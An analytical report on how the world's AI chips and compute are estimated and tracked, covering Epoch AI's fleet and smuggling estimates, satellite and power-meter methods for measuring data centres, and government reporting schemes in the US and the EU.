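Suppose one customer bought about 10% of the chips from the vendor with $40 billion of revenue, but the share could be anywhere from 7% to 13%. The central estimate is 133,000 chips. If the errors in the customer's share and the vendor's total go the same way, the true number could be as low as 75,000 or as high as 231,000. The top of that range is 3.1 times the bottom, compared with 1.7 times for the vendor's total.

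Both errors are unlikely to be at their extremes together. If they're independent, and the two ranges span factors of $f_1$ and $f_2$, the combined range spans roughly

$$f = \exp\sqrt{(\ln f_1)^2 + (\ln f_2)^2}$$

which is 2.2 here. The same thing happens in Epoch AI's estimate for Google DeepMind at the end of 2025:

| | Estimate (H100e) | 90% range | Top ÷ bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips that Google owns | 4.98 million | 4.25–5.85 million | 1.4 |
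| Chips in operation | 3.42 million | 2.62–4.55 million | 1.7 |
| Compute for Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 2.5 |

The second row allows for chips that Google has bought but not yet installed. The third row multiplies by DeepMind's share, which Epoch AI estimates at 32–67%. Google has said that about half of its AI compute goes to its cloud business, but DeepMind's models also run there. Epoch AI says the rest of the split involves "significant guesswork". Even the first row may be too precise, because it treats errors in the estimates of Google's TPU and Nvidia fleets as independent.

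Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these figures for the five laboratories:

| Laboratory | Estimate, end of 2025 (H100e) | 90% range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Its own disclosure of 1.9 gigawatts |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google's fleet and an estimated share of it |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | A leaked OpenAI memo |
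| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta's fleet and an estimated share of it |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Chip counts at its two Memphis sites |

The ranges for OpenAI and DeepMind overlap too much to rank one above the other on this evidence. The five central estimates total 6.1 million, about 30% of all AI chips sold by then.

Epoch AI's estimate for Anthropic relies on a figure from OpenAI, which told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity, about three-quarters as much as OpenAI. Epoch AI gives the estimate a wider margin because a rival supplied the figure. Reported spending suggests a larger gap, since Anthropic paid $6.8 billion for cloud compute in 2025, 42% as much as OpenAI. This may be because Anthropic uses cheaper chips or added most of its capacity late in the year. The two methods give similar results for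 OpenAI, with 1.64 million H100-equivalents based on its spending and 1.74 million based on its power disclosure.

In April 2026, a mistake in dividing chips among owners inflated Epoch AI's estimate of the world total. Epoch AI had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from the category "Other", so it counted about 1 million H100-equivalents twice, around 5% of the total. Mistakes of this kind usually shouldn't affect the total, because chips wrongly added to one owner's count are missing from another's. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) for the owners data shows that it corrected the error nine days after the launch.

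### Machines and models that leave no record

Revenue covers every chip a vendor sells. Pilz and colleagues instead counted individual machines, and estimate that the more than 500 AI supercomputers in their dataset make up only 10–20% of the world's capacity. The dataset includes 20–37% of Nvidia's H100s and H200s but less than 4% of Google's TPUs. It includes about 43% of the H100s that Meta said it had but none of Amazon's H100s. Nvidia and AMD gain customers when a buyer announces a big machine, but Google gains little by describing chips it keeps for itself. Companies also tend to announce only their largest systems.

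Pilz and colleagues nevertheless believe that the country shares in their data, with 75% of performance in the United States and 15% in China, are broadly representative. This may be right, since the data seem to cover both countries about equally well. The data are a much worse guide to companies' shares, because they include hardly any TPUs and so can't show whether Google owns a quarter of the world's AI compute.

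Epoch AI's revenue-based estimates also leave out the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, as well as those from Intel and several start-ups. Epoch thinks all of these together are likely to be less than 10% of the world's stock, partly because it would have heard about anything bigger.

Developers often don't disclose even what kind of chip they used. In *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) examined the 4,000 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. They searched each model's description, code and research paper for signs of the training hardware, such as CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, and had a language model judge the weaker hints. They found no sign for more than 40% of the models.

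The true share is probably higher, because a mention of CUDA may only mean that the finished model runs on Nvidia chips. A positive result identifies the chip's maker, but not how many chips the developer used or for how long. Requiring developers to name their hardware would make such surveys more complete, but still wouldn't show how many chips they used.

### Smuggled chips

The world total already includes smuggled Nvidia chips, because Nvidia booked a sale when it delivered them to the first buyer, but their real owners are missing from the record. The owners dataset at first left smuggled chips out of China's share, which it put at just over 5%. At the end of April 2026, Epoch AI added them as a separate category, based on its *Diversion and resale* (2026). The central estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, about 3% of the world's stock, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6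 million. At the top of that range, China would have obtained more compute through smuggling than legally.

Epoch AI made two estimates and combined them. One adds up the cases reported in indictments and press investigations, a total of about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for almost 90% of this: servers that Supermicro employees allegedly diverted, and chips apparently missing from the data centres of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Epoch AI then adjusts the total for allegations that may be false and for undetected smuggling. Drawing on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, it assumes that about a quarter of smuggling is detected, with a range of 10% to 80%. The adjusted estimate has a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents.

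The other estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China (38–150 in 2024) by the number of chips each sells in a year (204–12,000), then adds chips that bypass these sellers, for a total of 700,000 chips. Averaging the two simulations narrows the range considerably, but this assumes they are independent. Some of the same chips and press reports probably appear in both, so the published range is likely too narrow.

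### Estimates that share a source

Epoch AI compares its smuggling figure with two others and finds them fairly close. The think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) estimated about 140,000 chips for 2024, and Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the estimates were independent, because Zakaria started from the CNAS figure for 2024 and Epoch AI took its ranges for the number of sellers and their sales from CNAS. CNAS called one of its inputs, a search of three Chinese online marketplaces, "patchy and likely unreliable". ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also uses Epoch AI's method for calculating H100-equivalents, so both ignore memory.

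Numbers can also change their meaning as people repeat them. In 2023, PC Gamer's *Nvidia sells half a million AI chips and bags $14.5 billion* relayed an Omdia estimate, reported by Tom's Hardware, that Nvidia had sold 500,000 H100s in one quarter. PC Gamer multiplied this by the usual price estimates of $20,000–40,000 and concluded that the result, $10–20 billion, fitted Nvidia's reported $14.5 billion. If Omdia had derived its count from Nvidia's revenue, that check was circular. Pilz and colleagues cite a report of 500,000 chips for what seems to be the same quarter, but as a count of the older A100. They also cite estimates of 500,000 H100s for the whole of 2023. These could be separate findings, but the matching figures suggest they may come from a single estimate.

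Two analysts' estimates can agree because someone has adjusted one to fit the other. Omdia estimated that Microsoft bought 485,000 Nvidia chips in 2024 and Meta 224,000. To compare these numbers with Bloomberg's revenue shares, Epoch AI scaled them so that the five hyperscalers made up 45% of Nvidia's revenue, a total it chose to be consistent with Bloomberg's. This gave Microsoft an 18% share, against Bloomberg's 19%. The match in the overall level isn't evidence for either estimate, because the scaling produced it. Omdia and Bloomberg also both estimate that Microsoft bought about twice as much as Meta, and that agreement is evidence for the ratio if they worked separately.

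Epoch AI's data on wafers, packaging and memory are a weak check on its chip sales data, because its *Methodology* for them takes the number of chips from the sales dataset. An overestimate in the sales dataset would also inflate the wafer, packaging and memory figures. Only a large error would be obvious, for instance if the chips needed more packaging than the industry could supply.

SemiAnalysis is probably the most widely shared source. Epoch AI relies partly on its estimates for the prices of Nvidia's chips, the volume of Huawei's, the discount for hyperscalers, and the shares of Google's and Meta's compute that go to their AI laboratories. If those estimates were badly wrong, all three of Epoch AI's datasets would be wrong too. The common source for the hyperscalers' Nvidia chips is Nvidia's remark that hyperscalers account for about half of its data-centre revenue. This figure is also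 partly an estimate, because many of the chips reach them through server makers. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia works out these indirect sales from purchase orders, product specifications and its own sales data, which outsiders can't see.

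## Checking the estimates against buildings and electricity

Most estimates of chip numbers start from what companies earn or disclose. Buildings provide separate evidence, because a company can keep its chip orders secret but can't easily hide a large data centre. A cluster of 100,000 recent Nvidia chips needs over 200 megawatts. Nearly all of that power turns into heat, which the operator has to remove with large outdoor fans. Epoch AI's data-centre project, which began as the Frontier Data Centers Hub, estimates power capacity largely from those fans.

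### From rooftops to megawatts

The project's researchers find sites through news reports, company announcements, permits and social media, and sometimes by accident. While looking for Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio, they came across Amazon and Microsoft data centres. Data centres look much like warehouses from above, so Epoch AI looks for a combination of features that warehouses lack: cooling equipment, a row of diesel backup generators and a nearby electrical substation.

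The cooling equipment is the most useful for measuring power. Epoch AI collected specifications for hundreds of cooling products and found that it could predict a unit's capacity from the number and diameter of its fans and the floor space it takes up. If a site has $n$ units that can each remove $c$ megawatts of heat, then

$$P_{\text{IT}} = \frac{n \times c}{k} \qquad\text{and}\qquad P_{\text{facility}} = P_{\text{IT}} \times \text{PUE}$$

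$P_{\text{IT}}$ is the power available to the computing equipment. The divisor $k$ allows for heat from other sources, such as power supplies and lighting. PUE (power usage effectiveness) is the whole facility's power divided by the computing equipment's power. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for everyone else unless it has better evidence.

At one of Google's buildings in Omaha, for example, an aerial image shows seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each. The model estimates their total cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts. A permit for the building lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts.

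Images also date the construction. Free pictures from the European Sentinel-2 satellite are coarse but frequent, so they are good for seeing when builders cleared the land and put on the roof. Counting fans takes commercial images with pixels of 30 centimetres or less. These can sometimes even show whether the fans are turning. In Epoch AI's *Satellite explorer*, the evidence that one building at Huawei's Horinger site is operating includes coloured smears on its cooling-tower fans. (Many satellites record each colour at a slightly different moment, so a moving blade appears in several places.)

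Permits are better than images for learning about plans. Diesel generators pollute the air, so American operators normally need an air-quality permit, and the application lists the number and size of the generators. Operators often install enough generators to run the whole site, though this is becoming less common at the largest sites. Permits can also be out of date by the time anyone builds, and many local governments, especially outside the United States, don't put them online.

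Cooling specifications alone would allow errors of up to a factor of two in the model's estimates. In practice, the estimates fell between 77% and 118% of reference values that Epoch AI had from other evidence, such as chip counts. But Epoch AI had tuned the model on those references, so errors at new sites are probably larger. It more cautiously expects an estimate of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. For an estimate of 500 megawatts, that means about a one-in-five chance that the true value is below 357 megawatts or above 700 megawatts.

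Misidentifying the equipment can cause much bigger errors. Epoch AI once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft building in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was implausible for a building that size. The model doesn't cover standard Amazon buildings, which can each hold tens of thousands of chips, because they have no obvious fans outside.

An estimate is easier to check when several sources cover the same site. Epoch AI has six for OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which range from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and it settled on 147. Colossus 1 in Memphis can also be checked against an outside source. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* puts the site's IT power at 340 megawatts, so the whole facility would need 476 megawatts at a PUE of 1.4. Cleanview, a commercial tracker that does its own satellite analysis, counts about 500 megawatts of supply there,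 from the grid and 12 gas turbines.

Outsiders can rerun Epoch AI's formulas, but reading the satellite images takes skill, and two careful analysts could classify the same fans differently. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out that Epoch AI's public method doesn't explain in detail how to analyse an image, and that SemiAnalysis sells its satellite-based model only to companies.

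### From megawatts to chips

Colossus 2 is a good worked example because its owner, SpaceX, has disclosed both chips and power. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, SpaceX described the first cluster as about 110,000 GB200 chips with 210 megawatts of "compute power", which Epoch AI takes to mean the power of the servers. That is 1,909 watts per chip, including each chip's share of the server's processors, memory and other parts. Epoch AI adds 14% for the rest of the computing equipment, which brings the total to 2,176 watts per chip.

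The name "GB200" is ambiguous, since it can also mean a module with two GPUs. The power figure shows that the 110,000 processors are single GPUs. If each were a pair, the servers would draw only 955 watts per GPU, about half of what Nvidia's ratings imply. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) gives 14.3 kilowatts for a server with eight chips of this generation, or about 1,800 watts per chip.

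Epoch AI estimates that the whole site had 946 megawatts of IT power in June 2026. Dividing by 2,176 watts gives 435,000 chips. Each is worth about 2.53 H100-equivalents, so the site has about 1.10 million. Other plausible figures for the draw give different answers:

| Assumed draw | Watts per chip | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, latest expansion | 2,073 | 456,000 | 1.15 million |
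| Colossus 2, first cluster | 2,176 | 435,000 | 1.10 million |
| Colossus 2, second cluster | 2,280 | 415,000 | 1.05 million |
| H100s, as at CoreWeave | 1,472 | 643,000 | 0.64 million |

The first three rows differ by only 10%. The last row uses the wrong generation of chip, so it overestimates the number of chips by 48% and underestimates compute by 42%. Identifying the chips matters more for estimating compute than measuring the power precisely, but satellite images don't show the chips. Where the owner hasn't disclosed the chip type, Epoch AI infers it from its estimates of what the company was buying about a quarter earlier.

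Epoch AI's figures for other sites, including Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* and Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, show how much this can matter:

| Site | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Horinger | 170 | 81,000 | 476 |
| Colossus 1 | 340 | 276,000 | 812 |
| Google Omaha | 237 | 199,000 | 840 |
| Colossus 2 | 946 | 1,112,000 | 1,175 |
| Google Omaha, planned for 2028 | 395 | 904,000 | 2,289 |

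Horinger has 18% of the power of Colossus 2 but only 7% of its compute, because its Huawei chips are less efficient. Compute per megawatt also changes over time. Epoch AI found that the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months and the record for compute every seven. At those rates, compute per megawatt at the largest sites rises by about 43% a year, so a year-old conversion factor would underestimate a new site's compute by about 30%.

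Colossus 2 also shows that evidence described as physical can depend on a company's own figures. SpaceX disclosed 210, 220 and "over 400" megawatts for three phases of construction. These add up to 830, and multiplying by 1.14 gives the 946 that Epoch AI reports. The headline figure therefore comes from the company, and the images serve as a check. Epoch AI calculates that the cooling could support about 850 megawatts of IT power and the gas turbines about 900. Both are close enough to make the disclosure believable, but this check wouldn't catch a 10% exaggeration.

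This check can catch larger errors. Cleanview puts the number of GPUs at Colossus 2 at roughly 550,000. By the calculation above, they would need about 1.2 gigawatts, much more than the cooling or the turbines could support in June. But another version of Epoch AI's summary lists the site at 1,246 megawatts, which would fit Cleanview's number, so any figure for Colossus 2 needs a date. According to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*, when Musk announced that the site had reached one gigawatt, an image published by Epoch AI researchers suggested that it had only about 350 megawatts of cooling. In SpaceX's *S-1/A*, a 2026 filing for its share sale, the company claims to have been the first to deploy a "gigawatt-scale" training cluster. Epoch AI estimated Colossus 2 at 490 megawatts in April. Adding Colossus 1 brings the total to only 830 megawatts, though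 it would pass a gigawatt if SpaceX was counting cooling too.

Images are even less useful for identifying who uses a site. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1's capacity, which didn't require any change to the building. Epoch AI knows about the deal because the companies announced it. Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind as the user at Omaha but marks this as speculative.

### Maps of existing and planned sites

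Epoch AI estimated on December 3, 2026 that its list of sites covered 46% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. Adding up the sites can't confirm the estimate of chip sales, because Epoch AI uses that estimate to calculate the coverage. The total can still set a floor. If researchers found more chips in buildings than vendors were estimated to have sold, one of the two counts would have to be wrong.

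Most of the missing compute is probably in smaller data centres. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* covers sites above roughly 100 megawatts at full size, with a lower threshold outside the United States. Smaller sites get less press coverage, and an ordinary commercial data centre may have AI chips in one hall and web servers in the next.

Xie, Bistline and colleagues (2026), in *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization*, tried to include such places. They compiled an inventory of 9,946 data centres of all kinds from public records, but found direct evidence of AI hardware or AI-specific construction at only 181. They trained a statistical model on features such as power density and liquid cooling to identify others resembling the confirmed sites. They treated sites with no evidence either way as unresolved, which seems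 right because few operators disclose what hardware they use.

Xie and colleagues' total for 2024 is 13.8 gigawatts, two-thirds of it in the United States. This allows a rough test of the sales estimates that doesn't depend on Nvidia's accounts. Epoch AI counts 20.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Dividing by 2.6, for a year's growth, implies about 7.8 million at the end of 2024. At CoreWeave's 1,472 watts each, they would need 11.4 gigawatts, which is within about 20% of Xie and colleagues' total. Some of that agreement may be luck, because the total includes mixed-use sites and some of the figures behind it cover cooling as well as computing equipment. Still, the test would probably have revealed a twofold error in the sales estimates.

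Other maps are harder to use as a check. *The Hidden Water Geography of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (Guidi and Dominici, 2026) maps 472 American sites with a combined 20.0 gigawatts, but it covers cloud data centres in general, not only those for AI. Guidi and Dominici published their code but withheld the sites' names and coordinates as commercially sensitive, so nobody else can check for duplicates or compare a site with an image. *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to infer likely locations from company reports, policy documents and news. It places over 90% of the leading firms' projected compute capacity in North America, Western Europe and the Asia–Pacific region. That may well be true, but a method based on documents tends to find data centres in places where companies and journalists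 write about them.

Plans are even more uncertain. Keenable's *138.5 announced gigawatts* (2026) lists 55 American campuses of at least one gigawatt each that companies had announced by the end of August. Their combined 138.5 gigawatts is about seven times the full facility power of all 96 sites that Epoch AI tracks worldwide. Keenable warns against treating the total as near-term demand and doesn't estimate how much of it companies will build.

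Epoch AI leaves out a planned site unless construction has started and completion seems reasonably likely. The largest site on its list, Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028, although Microsoft paused work on the second phase in January 2025. Chen and colleagues instead assume that firms expand at 15%, 25% or 35%, so their forecasts don't depend on which projects go ahead.

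Xie and colleagues multiply each planned site's capacity by a "realization factor" that depends on its stage of development. They then allow for the years it takes to fill a new building and for the share of capacity in use. As an invented example, suppose a company announces 1,000 megawatts, the realization factor is 50%, the building is half full in its first year, and the equipment runs at 70% of capacity. The expected load that year is 175 megawatts, before cooling. The realization factor is the hardest of these numbers to know, and there seems to be no good public estimate of the share of announced AI capacity that companies eventually build. A public data system could produce one fairly cheaply by recording every announcement and checking each site a few years later.

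### Evidence from electricity meters

Two papers from late 2026 examine what electricity meters could reveal besides how much power a site uses.

In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) ask whether someone with a power meter outside a data centre could distinguish training from inference. In large training runs, the chips all compute at once, then exchange results, and repeat. Power use rises and falls with each round, about once a second. Inference doesn't have this shared rhythm because users' requests start and finish at different times.

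The training rhythm drifts, for instance when a chip overheats and the others have to wait for it, so a test for one fixed frequency tends to miss it. Kimpson and colleagues' method splits five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second pieces, measures the strength of each frequency in each piece, and looks for a strong signal whose frequency changes only gradually from one piece to the next. They set the alarm threshold so that 1% of inference samples would trigger it.

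With 200 simulated samples of each kind, the method detected every training run when the drift was small or moderate and 96% when it was most extreme. A fixed-frequency test detected 98% without drift but only 23% with moderate drift. These figures assume that the operator isn't trying to hide anything. A false-alarm rate of 1% would also mean about three alarms a day at a site that did only inference, because a day has 288 five-minute periods. The method still detected at least 87% of runs against the most effective simulated disguise when it was applied over a full day with a stricter threshold that gives false alarms for 0.1% of runs.

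All of this data came from a computer model. The training part follows earlier research on grid stability, but Kimpson and colleagues had to build the inference part themselves and choose how strongly its power fluctuates. Other equipment that cycles about once a second could also trigger the alarm. The results are promising enough to justify a trial at a real data centre, which would need a meter that takes at least two readings a second. Parshall notes that American smart meters typically record every 15 minutes or every hour.

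In his own paper, Parshall asks whether slower readings from the grid could reveal small, undeclared clusters. The smallest he considers has 16 H100s. At 80% of their rated power, the servers draw about 16 kilowatts, and cooling brings the total to about 26, as much as 20 American households use. This would clearly stand out on a home's meter, but about 943,000 of the 5.9 million commercial buildings in the United States average more than 25 kilowatts, so Parshall adds a second test for businesses. Most use much less power at night, while AI chips can run around the clock, so he flags a building if its average load is more than 90% of its peak in a typical month.

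In a collection of real meter readings, this test flagged 6 of 796 ordinary buildings, or 0.8%. In a simulation of the national building stock, it flagged about 7.5 of 492,000. At the first rate, the test would raise about 3,700 false alarms across all 492,000 buildings. The real readings come from a convenience sample, but the simulated buildings may be too regular, so the higher number seems safer for planning inspections. Both samples include only buildings that average at least 50 kilowatts, about twice the load of the smallest cluster. The conclusion that the test would catch a cluster with its own meter assumes that the cluster runs almost constantly.

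Utilities have found loads of this size before. In British Columbia, BC Hydro compared the power entering parts of its network with the total on customers' meters, and used the gaps to locate cannabis growers stealing electricity. Parshall estimates that each site used 20–40 kilowatts. BC Hydro eventually cut the theft by over 80%. A material balance for chips applies the same idea, since the units produced have to match the units accounted for.

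When a cluster shares an electricity meter with a much larger business, the reading doesn't show the cluster's use separately, so finding the cluster would require inspecting buildings in person. Parshall calculates that between 2,600 and 6,700 random inspections a year would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of about 130 small clusters within two years. The number depends on which businesses count as possible hosts, and he assumes that inspectors find any cluster in a building they visit. For comparison, the US workplace safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections a year.

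Parshall leaves out sites that generate their own electricity. Cleanview reports that Colossus 2 runs on its own turbines without utility power, so a count based on grid meters would miss the site with the most AI compute in Epoch AI's records.

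## Requiring companies to report

The US government can order SpaceX to disclose how many chips are at Colossus 2, so it doesn't need to count the turbines there to learn how large the site is. Whether such orders produce good data depends on their legal basis, who has to answer which questions, and what officials do with the answers. Governments have tried several combinations of these since 2021, with mixed results.

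### Legal power

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, from October 2023, came closest to a census of AI compute. It told the Commerce Department to make companies report any large computing cluster they owned or acquired, including its location and total computing power. Developers also had to report on models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly, but it hadn't finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. If the reporting requirement had been set by statute, repealing it would have taken an act of Congress.

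The Energy Information Administration (EIA), which Congress created in 1977, a few years after the first oil shock, has a firmer legal basis. It can make its surveys mandatory, but it normally has to publish the questions and invite comments first. In 2024 it tried to skip that step for a survey of cryptocurrency mines, which are another kind of data centre. The journalist Laila Kearney reports that the EIA began the survey under emergency authority, then halted it after a mining company and an industry group sued. The EIA agreed to destroy the answers it had already received.

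For data centres in general, the EIA took the slower route. In March 2026 it launched pilot studies in Texas, in Washington state, and around Northern Virginia and Washington, DC (EIA, 2026). It identified 196 companies and asked each about at least one data centre. Answering was voluntary because the EIA's general approval for pilots doesn't let it compel answers. The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) published the agency's plan to follow the pilots with a mandatory survey. On November 27 the EIA proposed an annual survey of data centres of at least one megawatt, with about 1,400 respondents. Comments are open until January 26, 2027, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026).

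Until the first answers arrive, even official American estimates depend on private data. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), produced at a national laboratory with funding from the Department of Energy, estimated the country's data-centre electricity use. Its input data came from three commercial research firms, including Omdia, whose numbers also appear in several of the chip estimates described earlier.

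商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, says that Congress passed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act on December 1, 2026. The act directs the EIA to add computing sites to Form 861, its yearly return for electric utilities. The report also says that federal regulators have approved a register of large electricity users in PJM, the grid that covers much of the eastern United States. Utilities there will have to list every customer that uses 50 megawatts or more.

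### Who reports, and above what size

| Scheme | Who reports | Threshold | H100s at the threshold | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU data-centre database | Owners and operators | 500 kilowatts of IT power | 340 | Collecting since 2024 |
| EIA annual survey | Data-centre companies | 1 megawatt of design capacity | 570 | Proposed, to start in 2027 |
| PJM register | Utilities | 50 megawatts | 28,000 | Approved |
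| US cluster duty | Companies with large clusters | $10^{20}$ operations per second | 50,000 | Revoked in January 2025 |

The fourth column uses CoreWeave's 1,472 watts per H100 and adds 20% for cooling in the second and third rows. The last row assumes 8-bit operations. With 16-bit operations, a company could have had 100,000 H100s before it had to report, so a threshold in operations per second should specify the number format.

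A low threshold catches small AI clusters but also many ordinary server rooms. In the EU's first round, only 55 of the 770 data centres that reported gave an IT power above 10 megawatts. A high threshold means much less paperwork and would still cover most AI compute, but companies can stay below it by splitting up their chips. The American reporting requirement for clusters counted only machines in a single data centre with fast connections between them, so a company with 40,000 H100s in each of two buildings would have had nothing to report. The EIA's proposal is better because it treats buildings that share power and cooling as one facility. For AI compute, adding up everything a company owns would be better still.

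It's also unclear who should fill in the form. In the EU's first reporting round, 54% of data centres were "colocation" sites, where a landlord provides the space, power and cooling, and tenants bring their own servers. The EU's consultants, EY and Borderstep (2025), note in *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability* that these landlords often can't see what their tenants' servers do, and that contracts may forbid them to share what they do know. Utilities can report a site's load without its tenants' help, but they don't know which chips it has and may not know about a site that runs on its own turbines.

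None of these four schemes collects data from the companies that sell chips. That seems like a missed opportunity, since returns from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon would cover most of the world's AI chips. If each company reported how many chips of each model it had delivered, a statistics office wouldn't need to guess prices or product mix, the weakest parts of the public estimates. But sellers often know only their first customer, so the office would still need operators to report what they had installed. It could then compare the two totals and investigate any difference.

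### What to ask, and how often

The EU asks about electricity, water, waste heat, renewable energy, floor area, data traffic and server capacity, but not the number of AI chips. EY and Borderstep suspect that the capacity measure was too vague for servers with GPUs. In its pilots, the EIA asked about energy sources, electricity consumption, site characteristics and some server metrics. Power is a poor substitute for a chip count, since the sites compared in the previous section differ almost fivefold in compute per megawatt. One extra question, on how many AI chips of each model were in place and powered on a given date, would fix this.

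Companies give bad answers even to simple questions the first time they report. EY and Borderstep judged the data from 76.8% of the responding data centres to be reliable. One of their checks divides a centre's yearly electricity use by its installed power, which gives the number of hours it would have to run at full power to use that much electricity. For some centres, the result was above 8,760, the number of hours in a year.

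The published averages also look odd. The average centre reported 17.1 megawatts of IT power, but only enough electricity to run its computing equipment at full power for 905 hours a year. Dividing the median electricity use by the median power gives about 4,200 hours, or roughly half load, which is much more plausible. A few operators may have entered watts where the form asked for kilowatts. If the equipment really ran at half load, about eight median-sized centres making this mistake would explain the average. Multiplying the average power by the number of centres would give several times the true capacity. EY and Borderstep are preparing automatic checks that would warn operators as they type, which should catch most such errors.

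Annual reporting is also slow for a market that grows this quickly. The EU's first round covered 2023, operators had until September 2024 to report, and the Commission published its assessment in July 2025. At 2.6-fold growth a year, the world's stock of AI chips would have more than quadrupled between the end of 2023 and the middle of 2025. Quarterly reports, as the Commerce Department proposed for clusters, would suit AI chips much better. They shouldn't burden large companies much, since these already prepare accounts every quarter. American grain exporters have to report even faster, by the next business day for large sales.

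### Secrecy, penalties and publication

In its first draft of the reporting rules, in December 2023, the European Commission proposed to publish the data in aggregated form. The final version, from March 2024, also made all information about individual data centres confidential. In *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law*, Schmidt and Joyner (2026) traced that clause to nearly identical proposals from Microsoft and DigitalEurope, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta. A Commission spokeswoman rejected the accusation of "ad verbatim copy-pasting" (The News, *EU denies bowing to tech lobby on data centre green impact*).

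According to Schmidt and Joyner's sources, the Commission worries that operators might stop reporting if it published each site's figures. That could happen, but reporting has been low even with those figures kept secret. EY and Borderstep count 770 reporting data centres out of an estimated 2,199, or 35%. The rate was 73% in Germany, 50% in France, 15% in Ireland and 7% in Sweden, and six countries supplied no usable data. The same secrecy applies in all 27 countries, so such large differences probably have more to do with how each country runs and enforces the scheme. The EU leaves penalties to national governments, and EY and Borderstep report that Ireland struggled to set up a system for collecting the data.

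The 35% response rate is uncertain because the estimate of 2,199 centres comes largely from a commercial directory that data centres join voluntarily, and it includes an unknown number that are too small to need to report. Of the 770 centres that reported, 608 were above the 500-kilowatt reporting threshold. If every centre in the estimate were above the threshold, the response rate would be 28%, and if half of them were, it would be 55%. No country could say how many data centres it had. A government that wants to penalise centres for not reporting first needs a list of those required to report, which it could build from grid connections and building permits.

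The European Commission publishes totals and averages on a dashboard. As a simple form of disclosure control, it leaves out any breakdown with fewer than three reporting centres. For Lighthouse Reports' *Data Centre Silence* (2026), journalists requested the full set of indicators in every member state. Lighthouse Reports has since challenged the Commission before the committee that oversees the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on access to environmental information. Ten legal scholars told Schmidt and Joyner that the secrecy clause may break EU transparency rules. Joyner and Schmidt (2026), in *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint*, reported that 35 members of the European Parliament asked the Commission in May 2026 to delete it.

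In September 2026 the Commission instead proposed a label for each data centre above 500 kilowatts. The first labels are expected in 2027 and a review by the end of 2028, according to The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026). The European Commission's *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026) reports that the Commission is also preparing minimum performance standards, with a proposal due in the second quarter of 2027. The journalists object in Lighthouse Reports' *Why we made a legal filing to the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee* (2026) that the labels show efficiency ratios instead of the real figures. Such ratios are useless for measuring compute, because a 5-megawatt site and a 500-megawatt site can be equally efficient.

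Companies have a reasonable case for keeping the exact mix of chips at a site secret, because it could reveal their plans to competitors. The case for hiding a large site's power capacity is much weaker, because competitors can already estimate it from permits and satellite images. The EIA has long published the capacity, location and owner of every American power plant of at least one megawatt, and power companies still compete. Publishing the same facts for data centres would also help outsiders check their estimates. For example, the EU holds IT power figures for 55 centres above 10 megawatts, which would provide a good independent test of Epoch AI's cooling model.

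### Asking chip makers and their customers

A shortage of ordinary chips that began in 2020 led governments to question companies further up the supply chain. *Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2022), by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, cites an industry representative who linked the shortage to 3 million fewer cars built in North America in 2021. Car makers said they couldn't get chips, chip makers said they were producing as many as they could, and officials had little data on where the problem was.

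In September 2021 the Commerce Department asked chip makers and buyers about their inventories, orders and bottlenecks. Answering was voluntary, but Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, warned that she could use compulsory powers if too few companies replied. *Governments’ role in the global semiconductor value chain #1* (2022), by the German think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung (now called interface), counts 164 respondents, of which only 44 were semiconductor companies and 55 were in industries that buy chips.

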